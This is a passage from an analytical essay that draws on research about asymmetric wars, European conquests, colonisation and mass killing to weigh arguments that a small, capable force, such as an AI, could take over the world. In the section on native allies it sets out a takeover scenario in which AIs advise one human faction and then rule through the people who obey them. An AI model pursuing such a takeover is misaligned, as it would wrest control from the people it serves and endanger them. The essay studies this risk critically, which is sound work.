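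| Period | Number of wars | Won by stronger side | Won by weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The last column slightly overstates the weaker side's success, because the article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. A bigger problem is that the measure of strength leaves out technology. The article lists the Second Opium War and the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95 as defeats for the stronger side, evidently because China had so many people, although the winners had better weapons and organisation. The data therefore reflect wide differences in numbers, and the better-armed side probably did even better in the nineteenth century than the table suggests.

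Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, looked more narrowly at guerrilla wars. They coded 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, as a win, draw or loss for the state. A draw meant that the state had to grant some of the insurgents' demands. Great powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War but only 40% afterwards. For other states, the share fell from 80% to 33%.

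Both datasets show a large decline in the stronger side's success while the most advanced armies became far more destructive. Their added firepower did little to help them make populations obey.

### Why the weaker side wins more often

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on the two sides' strategies. A direct approach targets the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one targets its will to fight. The indirect approach is guerrilla war for the weaker side and, for the stronger side, what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by attacking civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76% of the wars. When they used opposite approaches, the weaker side won 63%, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. He thinks the weaker side wins these wars because they last longer, and people who were promised a quick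 victory turn against a long war.

The pattern may be real, but it explains little of the decline in the stronger side's success rate. The share of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from 5.9% in 1800–1849 to 22.2% in 1950–1998. If the stronger side's success rates against same and opposite approaches had each stayed constant, that change would have lowered its overall success rate by about six percentage points, but the actual drop was about 39. Lyall and Wilson also object that his simple comparisons don't control for other differences between the wars, such as terrain or type of government.

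Their own explanation is that armies became mechanised. Before the First World War, soldiers got much of their food from local people, often by force, and learned who was who in the process. Modern armies bring their own fuel and spare parts and live on large bases. They can destroy almost anything they find, but they struggle to tell insurgents from everyone else. When they punish the wrong people, they drive others to join the insurgency.

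Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation as the number of soldiers per military vehicle. In wars after 1917, the most mechanised quarter of armies had a 50% lower chance of winning than the least mechanised quarter, with other factors held constant. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, and other states won 41 of 103.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–2004. The 4th Infantry Division had about ten soldiers per vehicle, while the 101st had about 68. The 101st ran 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. A task force that included the 4th had 35,000 soldiers, far more than the 101st, but ran only 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. Lyall and Wilson judged that the 101st did better, although they call the comparison suggestive. It relies partly on the experience of one of them, who was a divisional planner in Iraq,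 and the 4th faced harder political conditions because it operated in Saddam Hussein's home region.

*Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl, 2023) found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed in 1989–2016. This counts somewhat against the explanation that mechanised armies can't tell who the insurgents are, because we might expect such armies to kill more civilians. But mechanisation also makes an army better at fighting, and the two effects could cancel out.

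There is firmer evidence that outside help for insurgents hurts the state, an effect that appears in Lyall and Wilson's data both before and after the First World War. After 1917, insurgents with both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country cut the state's estimated chance of winning by 87%, compared with insurgents who had neither. The exact size is doubtful because the confidence interval includes a fall of 119%, which is impossible for a probability. Foreign occupiers also did worse than home governments after 1917 but not before, which fits the view that nationalism made people less willing to accept foreign rule.

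The political scientist Andrew Mack offered another explanation in 1975, arguing that big nations lose small wars because they care less about them. Only the weaker side is fighting for survival, so the stronger side gives up first. On this account, a wider gap can weaken the stronger side's resolve. Arreguín-Toft replies that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. He also points out that a constant gap in power cannot explain why results changed over time.

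His own account of Vietnam nevertheless relies heavily on will. By his estimate, the United States had about 50 times North Vietnam's strength and had defeated it militarily by 1969, but it withdrew in 1973 because the American public had turned against the war. Will seems to matter a great deal in wars far from home, but it should matter less when the stronger side's own people live on the disputed land and have nowhere else to go.

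### When the stronger side wants the population gone

Most of these limits apply to a stronger side that wants to rule people or leave behind a government they will accept. An army that intends to remove everyone doesn't need to know which villagers are insurgents or have the villagers' cooperation afterwards.

Arreguín-Toft states that guerrilla war depends on the enemy's restraint. The fighters avoid battle by leaving their farms, families and towns in enemy hands, which makes sense only if the enemy won't destroy them. When the British took the Boer capital of Bloemfontein in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender, and their faith in British decency decided them in favour of a guerrilla war. The British then put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than the combatant casualties of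 both sides combined. The British had not intended those deaths. The Boers lost the war, but most of them stayed in the country under British rule.

The Russians fought the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859. They could not beat fighters who attacked from the forests of Chechnya and disappeared again, so they cut the forests down.

Arreguín-Toft warns that brutality backfires when a state wants lasting political control. France used torture to defeat insurgents in Algiers in 1957, but the publicity strengthened resistance in Algeria and opposition in France, and France gave up the country within a few years. A survey of research described by the Dupuy Institute found no clear, direct relationship between civilian deaths and success against insurgents. But neither point gives a group much protection against removal, because future resistance is a much smaller problem for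 a state when hardly any of the group are left to govern.

American restraint in Vietnam had a similar effect. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, concluded in 1967 that reaching North Vietnam's breaking point would have meant virtual genocide. The United States failed to impose its will partly because it was unwilling to do that, so its failure is weak evidence of whether North Vietnam could have survived an enemy that was willing.

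The stronger side still has to find people in mountains or forests, who have little reason to surrender, and other powers may step in. Lyall and Wilson reran their analysis without Germany's and Japan's wars against insurgents in the Second World War, because those states plausibly lost to third parties. Both had been willing to kill civilians on an enormous scale, and defeat by other great powers stopped them. A stronger side with no rival of its own size wouldn't face that risk.

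The historical record probably understates how often removal succeeds. Lyall and Wilson say they have surely missed some nineteenth-century insurgencies, especially where states destroyed the insurgents' whole society. Those missing cases would all be victories for the stronger side.

This complicates the formula *w* × *r*, because the chance of winning depends on what counts as a win. A stronger side might have an even chance of ruling a population and a much better chance of removing it. Failing to rule a population can also lead a state to try to remove it, which can make *r* higher. Lyall and Wilson cite research by Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay as evidence that frustrated states facing entrenched insurgencies typically turn to mass killing of civilians.

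## What decided the European conquests

The most famous victories by tiny forces came nearly four centuries before Omdurman, when Europeans had no machine guns and their handguns were slow to load. Most arguments about AI that draw on these victories start from *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), which claims that small bands of Spaniards and Portuguese took huge territories or trade routes with only a modest lead in technology and cunning. If so, an AI could take over the world without starting with most of the world's power or inventing weapons far beyond our own. Kokotajlo is not a historian and relied heavily on Wikipedia, but most of his outline of the three cases is uncontroversial.

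### Three small forces

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. His expedition was illegal because the Spanish governor of Cuba had not authorised it. He marched towards Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs' island capital of more than 200,000 people, and gained allies on the way among peoples who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés into the city, and Cortés later took him prisoner.

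In 1520 a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's landed to arrest him. He left 200 men in the Aztec capital, surprised the newcomers near the coast and added the survivors to his army. By the time he got back, the city was turning on the Spaniards, who had to fight their way out at night. They recovered in Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state hostile to the Aztecs. In May 1521 Cortés attacked the capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. They defeated 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

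Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire was larger than the Aztecs', but it was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war. Atahualpa, who won the civil war, agreed to meet him. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his retinue and gave orders through him for months before killing him. He then took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals, and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not control the whole region until 1572.

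In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he got more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success by writing that he had completed the plan by 1513, the year he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea.

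Kokotajlo argues that three such successes from one corner of Europe within a few decades can't be luck, and that the conquerors had few failures, but they had more than he allows. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. These failures don't refute Kokotajlo, who claims only that a small force can *occasionally* conquer a large region, but they make it harder to say how often that happens.

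### Steel, horses and ships

*Burying the White Gods* (2003), an article in the *American Historical Review*, attributes the Spanish victory in Mexico mainly to technology. It rejects the popular story that the Aztecs lost because they took the Spaniards for gods. Cortés never wrote that anyone did, and the legend that the god Quetzalcoatl would return from the east developed only decades after the conquest.

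Native archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire a gun, but metal armour stopped most of their arrows, while Spanish crossbow bolts and bullets went through cotton armour. On open ground, three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout, and small groups of riders could raid a market for food before anyone organised a defence. When Cortés attacked again after his retreat from Tenochtitlan, he fought for several weeks before he recorded a single Spanish death. Ships mattered too. His shipbuilder made a small fleet for the lake around the city, and it sank large numbers of canoes in the final siege.

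The Spaniards needed room to use this advantage. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans died on the narrow causeways as they fled the city. Twice, ambushes in gorges killed more than 40 Spaniards. Cramped ground hurt the outnumbered Spaniards because horses and long-range weapons need space, although under Lanchester's laws it should help the smaller side.

*Burying the White Gods* nevertheless concludes that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have succeeded. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible because Spain could send another expedition after losing one, while the Aztecs had no way to attack Spain.

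Kokotajlo thinks that technology was necessary but not sufficient. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and infers that the Spaniards had some other advantage as well, probably skill in strategy and diplomacy. But the warriors would also have had no ships arriving with more men, horses and gunpowder, so they might have failed even if they had been as skilled as Cortés.

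### Native allies

Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall stresses that the Spaniards relied heavily on native and Black allies, who vastly outnumbered them. He argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

The Spaniards' allies largely explain how 500 men could bring down an empire. If each Spaniard was a match for 20 opponents, the invented rate used earlier, the 1,000 Spaniards of 1521 counted for 20,000 fighters. Adding 80,000 allies, the lowest estimate, brought their side to 100,000, equal to the 100,000 opponents in that example.

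The Spaniards could still have decided the outcome. Tlaxcala had been fighting the Aztecs for generations without beating them. In the ratio form of the contest success function, with *m* at 10, a side with a strength of 80,000 has about a 10% chance of beating a side with a strength of 100,000. Adding a Spanish strength of 20,000 to the weaker side raises its chance to 50%. A small force with a large capability advantage can matter far more when it joins an existing rivalry than when it fights alone.

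According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Restall accepts that weapons mattered but regards the idea that they explain everything as a modern form of the old belief in European superiority. The Native American news outlet ICT reports that he attributes the Aztecs' fall to disease, rivalries in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel.

*Burying the White Gods* accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or died without their allies, but argues that technology kept those allies loyal. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés before they joined him. By his own account, he burned more than ten of their villages, one with over 3,000 houses, when no warriors were there to defend them, and guarded his own camp day and night so that they could not do the same to him. The Tlaxcalans already had a powerful enemy in the Aztecs and could not withstand a second. Cortés had reasons to exaggerate in letters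 to his king, but if he was roughly right, he used his lead in capability to recruit the allies he needed, so the two explanations, allies and weapons, are compatible.

The Spaniards' allies also faced a commitment problem. Once the Aztecs were defeated, the Spaniards no longer needed Tlaxcala as much, and nobody could make them keep their word. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards later asserted control over the whole region, violating the treaties they had signed with their allies.

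He infers from this that an AI takeover might begin with a war between two groups of people, one of them advised by AIs. If that side won, the AIs might end up in charge and could use the people who obeyed them to put down those who didn't.

### Captured rulers

Taking a ruler hostage can keep an empire from using its strength. When Pizarro seized Atahualpa, the Inca troops nearby backed away, probably because they feared the strange weapons and didn't want to get their emperor killed. The Incas kept following Atahualpa's orders for months while 168 foreigners held him prisoner.

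In Mexico, the same tactic seems to have achieved much less. In the traditional account, which Kokotajlo follows, Cortés seized Moctezuma soon after arriving in November 1519 and ruled through him for months. *Burying the White Gods* gives several reasons to doubt this. About 500 Spaniards depended on a city of a quarter of a million people for food. Cortés sent no word of his triumph during those months, although he had men who could build ships. The other conquistadors contradicted him and one another about how much control the Spaniards had. Cortés also had a legal motive to invent an early surrender, because the Spanish king could annex land only if its ruler submitted voluntarily or the Spaniards won it in a just war.

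The article concludes that Cortés probably put Moctezuma in irons in April 1520, when the force sent to arrest Cortés landed and he had nothing left to lose. If so, the Spaniards held the emperor for less than three months before the city's people drove them out.

Taking a ruler hostage works best against centralised states, because a hostage is useful only if people obey him. The organisation that lets an empire raise large armies can therefore help an invader who captures its ruler. The Maya had many rulers, so capturing one gave the Spaniards no hold over the others, and the last independent Maya kingdom lasted until 1697.

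### Experience of earlier conquests

Kokotajlo suggests that the missing factor is experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent decades building forts along the African coast. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done in Mexico and copied much of it. The Incas apparently knew nothing of this, which helps explain why Atahualpa agreed to the meeting.

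This kind of advantage disappears as the other side learns. Manco Inca had watched the Spaniards at close range, and his army wiped out whole columns of them. The Mapuche of southern Chile took up riding within a few decades of first meeting Spanish cavalry, and they stayed independent into the nineteenth century.

Kokotajlo accepts that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same benefit. That may be true, but the conquests aren't evidence for it, because neither side was more intelligent than the other.

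### Disease

Critics of Kokotajlo's essay mainly objected that he had underrated disease. Smallpox came to Mexico in 1520 and ravaged Tenochtitlan between the Spaniards' retreat and their final attack. In the Andes, an epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war. Matthew Barnett, one of the critics, pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no more advanced than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans already had some immunity to Old World diseases, and Europeans there died of disease in large numbers.

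Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that small forces can win in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three history books. He had several replies:

- Albuquerque succeeded without any help from disease.
- Most of the soldiers on both sides in Mexico were native, so smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies.
- Even if disease destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, a force that began 10,000 times weaker would still be 1,000 times weaker, so its victory would still need explaining.
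- If disease kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there doesn't show that technology and experience were too weak to win.

The third reply depends on whether losing 90% of a population means losing 90% of its power. Barnett thought an empire that lost that many people would lose nearly all its power, because its chain of command and food supply would collapse. But both were wrong to apply the 90% figure to the decisive battles, since most of the population loss in the Americas came in the decades after the capitals fell. In 1521 the Aztecs still had tens of thousands of warriors and held out for about three months. Disease probably hurt them most by killing leaders and weakening the city during the siege, and we can't tell whether they would have won without it.

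Albuquerque's case supports Kokotajlo's argument less than Kokotajlo suggests, because Albuquerque took a chain of ports and left the great land empires alone. The three cases do not show that a modest lead is enough to conquer an empire. The invaders of the Americas had a wide lead, at least in weapons and transport, and disease helped them. Albuquerque had only a modest lead in Asia and no help from disease.

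The Philippines may come closest to a cleaner test, in which Europeans had a wide lead but no help from disease. Smallpox had probably reached the islands before the Spaniards did, yet a few hundred Spaniards with local allies took Manila in 1571 and went on to control much of the lowlands. However, they faced small chiefdoms rather than an army like the Aztecs'.

### Asia and Africa before industry

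The usual explanation for Europe's wider expansion is the "military revolution". As Kinkel (2019) summarises it in a review of *Empires of the Weak*, guns and new kinds of fortress forced European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to build larger and better-trained armies, with bureaucracies to manage them. These innovations are then supposed to have enabled Europeans to expand across the world.

In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that the defining features of Europe's military revolution were missing overseas. European states fought one another with massed armies, but they sent small expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. He attributes their expansion before the Industrial Revolution to their ability to find local allies and, above all, to their deference to powerful states. On this view, the Portuguese kept their Asian ports partly because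 they didn't challenge the empires inland.

Larger efforts often went badly. The Portuguese and the Habsburgs poured men and money into North Africa and gained little, according to the Asian Review of Books review of *Empires of the Weak*. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) argue that the artillery fortress was the only European military asset that proved useful everywhere. Yet the Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698 despite its European-style fortifications.

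Sharman's case is strong for land warfare in Asia before about 1750, but it fits the next half-century less well. At Plassey in 1757, the East India Company's army of about 3,000, most of them Indian, beat perhaps 50,000 men after conspiring with one of the opposing commanders, who held his troops back. The Company then used Bengal's taxes to hire more Indian soldiers. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any Indian state, and it defeated the powerful kingdom of Mysore in 1799. The Company did this without industrial weapons, but it needed credit, administration and control of the sea, which are also part of a capability gap. Europeans already controlled about 35% of the globe by 1800, when industrialisation was barely under way outside Britain.

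Like Cortés, the Company turned a small initial advantage into a large one by recruiting local people. It recruited them over decades by paying wages, whereas Cortés had used terror and promises.

### The same tools in different places

The historian Daniel Headrick, in *Power over Peoples* (2010), argues that a technological lead gives power only in particular environments. Portuguese warships could beat almost anything on the open Indian Ocean but were much less useful in shallow water or on rivers. Horses helped to conquer Mexico and Peru, but in much of tropical Africa they soon died of a disease carried by tsetse flies. A Portuguese army that went up the Zambezi in the early 1570s lost most of its men and horses, largely to disease.

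Nineteenth-century inventions changed which places Europeans could reach. In 1841 a British expedition steamed up the Niger and lost about a third of its Europeans, mostly to fever. In 1854 the crew of another expedition up the river took quinine every day, and nobody died. Steamboats also let the British carry guns deep into China in the war of 1839–42. But steamboats were no help in the mountains of Afghanistan, where an entire British army of about 4,500 men died in January 1842 as it retreated from Kabul through snowy passes.

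Kokotajlo's and Barnett's views on Africa are partly compatible. Disease did hold Europeans back, but how much it did so depended on their medicine, which is itself a capability. By 1850, Europeans had a larger lead in weapons over African states than in 1550 and were also better able to survive the diseases there, so the late conquest of Africa doesn't show which mattered more.

The same goes for any single figure for the size of a gap. A group may be a century ahead on a plain or at sea but have no usable lead in a forest, so *w* depends on where the two sides fight as well as on how far apart their capabilities are.

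### Who was colonised, and when

In *Who was colonized and when?*, Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016) tested statistically whether wider gaps generally led to conquest, which case studies can't show. They found that societies with longer histories of farming and statehood, and with more advanced technology in 1500, were less likely to become western European colonies, and that those that were colonized tended to be colonized later.

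The figures below come from an earlier working paper, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, by Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein. It covers 111 present-day countries outside Europe, home to about 95% of the non-European population. Western European powers colonised 92 of them at some point between 1463 and 1937.

The economists used three measures of early development: an index of how long and how fully home-grown states had ruled a country's territory, the number of centuries since its people came to rely on farming, and an index of the technologies they used in 1500, such as writing, ploughs, steel and firearms. They tested each measure in a separate regression that controlled for distance from Europe, latitude and malaria. A negative coefficient means that a higher score made colonisation less likely. The last column gives the change in the odds of colonisation (the chance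 that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) when a country's score moves from the average for the early colonies to the average for countries never colonised.

| Measure | Average, colonised before 1842 | Average, colonised from 1842 | Average, never colonised | Coefficient | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State history (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 | −2.12 | −61% |
| Technology in 1500 (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 | −2.21 | −59% |
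| Centuries of farming | 31 | 41 | 70 | −0.035 | −75% |

The farming result has the strongest statistical support, while the other two are significant only at the 10% level. The three measures overlap so much that only farming remains significant when the model includes all three.

With every factor included, the model explains about 56% of the variation in which countries Europeans colonised. This figure is a pseudo-R², which is only roughly equivalent to a share explained. The development measures alone explain about 25%, and geography and malaria explain about 51% without them. For the date of colonisation, the figures are 47%, 22% and 34%.

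A country one standard deviation further from Europe by sea had about a third of the odds of being colonised. A mile over land lowered the odds as much as eleven to sixteen miles by sea, which is close to some estimates of how much more land transport cost than sea transport before railways. Countries far from the equator were also less likely to become colonies.

Malaria had no significant effect on whether Europeans colonised a country, but it had a strong effect on when they did. For a country colonised in the late eighteenth century, an increase of one standard deviation in malaria is associated with a delay of roughly 80 years, and the same increase in technology with a delay of about 60 years. This fits Headrick's account, in which disease kept Europeans out until they had better medicine.

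The malaria measure doesn't capture how vulnerable people in the Americas were to smallpox, so some of the apparent effect of development may be due to disease. When the economists looked only at Africa and Asia, they got similar results for whether a country became a colony, which suggests that development mattered apart from disease. But among the 62 colonised countries there, the development measures explained only 6.8% of the variation in when they were colonised.

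Present-day countries are not independent cases either. Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua count as three cases, although the Spaniards took all of them in 1524. The 19 countries classed as "never colonised" include seven that Russia conquered and two, South Korea and Taiwan, that Japan ruled.

The results also don't separate what Europeans could take from what they wanted to take. *Land productivity and colonization* (2022), a study of 136 countries, found that Europeans favoured places with productive land, and that several factors from earlier research became insignificant once its model included land productivity. Settlers needed to feed themselves, and Europe was short of food. If the study is right, the apparent success of advanced societies in defending themselves may be partly due to a lack of European interest.

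The statistics and the case studies support the view that a wider gap makes conquest more likely, although distance, disease and local alliances could hasten conquest or delay it for centuries. They are much weaker evidence about *r*, the chance that the winner removes the loser. The study counts a country as colonised whether the Europeans taxed its people or took their land. Guatemala and Argentina are both among the early colonies, but most Guatemalans today have substantial Indigenous ancestry, while most Argentines have mainly European ancestry.

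## Why some victors keep the defeated and others remove them

Spain colonised both Guatemala and Argentina, so victory alone can't explain why the people there fared so differently. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word "genocide", wrote in 1944 that an oppressor can impose its own national pattern on a population that it allows to remain, or on the territory alone, after removing the population and settling its own people there (quoted in McDonnell and Moses 2005). The first is subjugation, and the second is total displacement.

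Removal frees the land of the defeated and whatever lies under it, and it ends the danger that they will revolt. But the victor loses the work they would have done and the taxes they would have paid, and it has to spend effort on killing them or driving them out. In purely material terms, removal is worthwhile for the victor if

land and resources freed + threat ended > labour lost + cost of removal

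### A model of the choice

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, model this trade-off for a country divided between two groups, one of which controls the government. In the 2010 version of *Strategic Mass Killings*, events happen in this order:

1. The groups decide whether to fight and, if so, how much effort to put in.
2. Their efforts determine the rebels' chance of taking power.
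3. The group that ends up in power decides how to share the country's income, and whether to kill members of the other group. It has to leave that group a minimum share, which depends on how many of them there are.

Expulsion has the same effect as killing in the model, since both make the other group smaller.

The minimum share gives the group in power a reason to kill, because the fewer opponents survive, the less they can claim. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a country of 100 people has oil worth 100, and the group in power has to share it in proportion to each group's size. The table shows what that group gains by removing ten of its opponents.

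| Size of group in power | Its oil income before | Its oil income after removing ten opponents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 88.9 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 55.6 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 22.2 | 2.2 |

The group in power has to weigh this gain against the lost work of those ten people and the effort of removing them. Most of the model's predictions follow from that comparison.

Mass killing is more likely when a country has large resource rents, meaning the income from resources such as oil minus the cost of extracting them. If the oil were worth 200, every gain in the table would double. Mass killing is less likely when labour is productive, because each person removed would have produced more.

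Limiting the winner's power can give it a reason to kill the defeated. A government that can keep all the oil for its own group gains nothing by killing the others, because it can leave them poor. If outside pressure or a new constitution forces it to share the oil in proportion to each group's size, killing the others increases its own group's share. Esteban and colleagues therefore warn that making a bad regime treat a minority better could lead to massacres. The warning would not apply to limits that also stop the regime from killing.

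Larger groups have more to gain from removing people, as the table shows. If removing ten people costs the group in power 5, a group of 80 would do it and a group of 20 would not. If the two groups are equal in size, either would do it at a cost of 5 but not at a cost of 6. Esteban and colleagues predict that mass killing is most likely in polarised countries, where two large groups face each other. But in the simplified version, polarisation can raise or lower the danger, depending on the cost.

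What each group expects to happen after the war also affects how hard it fights. If only the larger group would kill the defeated, the smaller one fights harder to prevent that. If both would, both fight harder.

The simplified version also suggests that a group that starts removing people has a reason to finish. The group of 80 gains 8.9 by removing the first ten of its 20 opponents and 11.1 by removing the other ten. It won't stop halfway unless the last survivors are much harder to find or their work becomes much more valuable.

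Esteban and colleagues see most of these conditions in Darfur, a region of Sudan where government-backed militias began killing and expelling civilians in 2003. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections. Productivity was low, and other countries seemed unlikely to intervene quickly. Of about 6.5 million people in the region, between 70,000 and 400,000 died and 1.8 million lost their homes.

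### How well the evidence fits

Esteban and colleagues use a count of about 50 episodes of mass killing since the Second World War, with between 12 and 25 million civilian deaths. Between 1960 and 2000, mass killings took place in 50 of 152 civil wars, about a third, and in none of the 23 wars between states. If wars between states carried the same risk as civil wars, the chance of no mass killings in 23 wars would be about one in 10,000.

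One explanation is that victors gain more from reducing a defeated group when that group has a claim on their budget. After a civil war, the two groups still share a country and a budget, so their relative numbers matter. A defeated foreign population has no such claim, so the winner gains less by reducing that population.

But few victors in those 23 wars kept the territory they had fought over, so most never had to decide what to do with its people. During the Second World War, Germany and Japan killed millions of civilians in the neighbouring countries they occupied. The absence of mass killing in later wars between states is therefore weak evidence that people are safe once a foreign power has conquered them.

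The statistical tests bear more directly on the trade-off. Esteban and colleagues compared countries and also followed individual ethnic groups over time to see which suffered massacres and forced resettlement. Oil, gas and diamonds raised the risk of mass killing, and the usual targets were small groups living in resource-rich places. A victor who removes such a group loses few workers and gains a lot of wealth. But small groups are also easier to kill or expel, so we can't tell from this result which of these considerations mattered most.

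The evidence on labour is less clear. Some earlier studies found less mass killing in richer countries, where workers produce more. Another found that the risk was highest at middle incomes, which the labour argument alone wouldn't predict.

Many earlier studies found that autocracies kill more than democracies do. Esteban and colleagues found that autocracy was no longer a significant factor once they allowed for some unmeasured differences and for the tendency of mass killing to continue from one year to the next. This is consistent with their view that political limits don't always protect people, but it doesn't show that such limits cause killing.

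The usual threshold for a mass killing is 50,000 deaths, which excludes many of the most relevant conflicts between groups with a wide capability gap. The Aboriginal population of Tasmania was far smaller than that, so its destruction could not meet the threshold.

### The helots

Ancient Sparta illustrates how labour can protect a defeated people from removal. The Spartans conquered the neighbouring region of Messenia and made its people helots, who farmed the land and handed over part of the crop. This left Spartan citizens free to train for war. Herodotus reports that seven helots accompanied each Spartan to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. If that was close to the usual proportion, the Spartans had good reason to fear a revolt, but they depended on the helots for food.

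The helots survived as a people, under terrible conditions. Sparta's magistrates declared war on them every year so that a Spartan could kill a helot without religious guilt. According to Thucydides, the Spartans once invited the helots who had served best in war to come forward and claim their freedom. They chose about 2,000, thinking that the boldest were the most likely to rebel, and then secretly killed them. Selective killing like this reduces the threat and preserves most of the workforce.

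Ober and Weingast note that helots couldn't be bought and sold. A Spartan who lost his helots therefore couldn't buy more, which gave him a further reason to keep them alive. In about 370 BC, a Theban army freed the helots of Messenia. Sparta lost much of its farmland and the people who worked it, and never recovered its former power.

The Spartans were too few to farm Messenia and did not want to, so they kept the local people to work the land. A conqueror with many landless people at home would have had less reason to keep the Messenians.

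### Colonies that wanted land and colonies that wanted labour

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe built his account of colonialism on this difference. In some colonies, a small number of Europeans lived off the work of the local people. In settler colonies, Europeans came to live on the land themselves, so the people already there were in the way. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), Wolfe argued that settler colonies follow a "logic of elimination", in which settlers dissolve the native society and build their own on its land. He distinguished this from genocide because settlers can also eliminate a society by absorbing its members.

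Wolfe's *Land, Labor, and Difference* compares Native Americans, African Americans, Afro-Brazilians and Aboriginal Australians. The first two cases are the most telling because the same colonists dealt with both peoples. They wanted labour from Africans, and a child born to an enslaved mother was a slave whoever the father was, which enlarged the workforce. From Native Americans they wanted land, and intermarriage reduced the number of people with a claim to it, because descendants came to count as less Native with each generation.

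The same pattern appears in a broader comparison of former European colonies. *Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) grouped about 90 of them by their population density in 1500.

| Former colonies | Average people per square kilometre, 1500 | Average European share of population, 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Less densely populated half | 0.8 | 18.7% |
| More densely populated half | 9.1 | 4.7% |

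Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a dense population gave Europeans labour they could force into mines and plantations. Densely populated places often also had a system of taxes or tribute that Europeans could take over. The authorities in such colonies discouraged other Europeans from settling, presumably because settlers would have interfered with the extraction. Sparsely populated places had little to extract and plenty of room for settlers.

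In 1536 a Spanish expedition founded Buenos Aires in a sparsely populated area whose people moved from place to place. The Spaniards couldn't enslave enough of them to grow food, so they starved and moved up the river to Asunción, in what is now Paraguay. More people lived there, and they were more settled, so the Spaniards enslaved them and stayed. When Europeans finally colonised Argentina, they came in larger numbers and used little forced labour.

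The comparison between colonies has three weaknesses as a test of the trade-off. Europeans may have avoided many densely populated places because malaria and yellow fever were common there. A large European share of the population in 1900 doesn't show how the earlier inhabitants had died or lost their land. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) also objects that the density figures don't properly measure how many people lived on a given area of farmland. A country that is mostly desert can have a low average density even if its fertile parts are crowded.

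Population density also depends partly on capability, which makes their effects hard to separate. Farming feeds many more people per square kilometre than hunting and gathering, so the most thinly populated places were often those where the capability gap with Europe was widest. If settlers displaced the peoples who were furthest behind, the cause could have been the gap, the low density or both.

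### When workers are replaceable

Usefulness may protect the defeated less than the helots' case suggests. *Extractive Labor* (2024) compares early colonial Peru with what is now the United States, and argues that colonial rulers killed off workers they depended on because they used race to mark those workers as disposable. It criticises Wolfe's field for treating elimination and the exploitation of labour as opposites.

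The trade-off can account for this if we measure the victor's loss from a worker's death by the cost of replacing that worker, which may be far less than the value of what the worker produced. Someone who produces goods worth 100 a year has little protection if a replacement costs 10. A mine owner who can get new forced labourers every year has no material reason to keep the present ones healthy.

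The Caribbean islands were fairly densely populated in 1500, so if victors spare people for their labour, the Spaniards should have kept the islanders alive. Most of them died soon after the Europeans arrived. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to disease, though forced labour and violence also contributed. Europeans then brought in enslaved Africans to grow sugar, so the colonies no longer depended on the labour of the original inhabitants.

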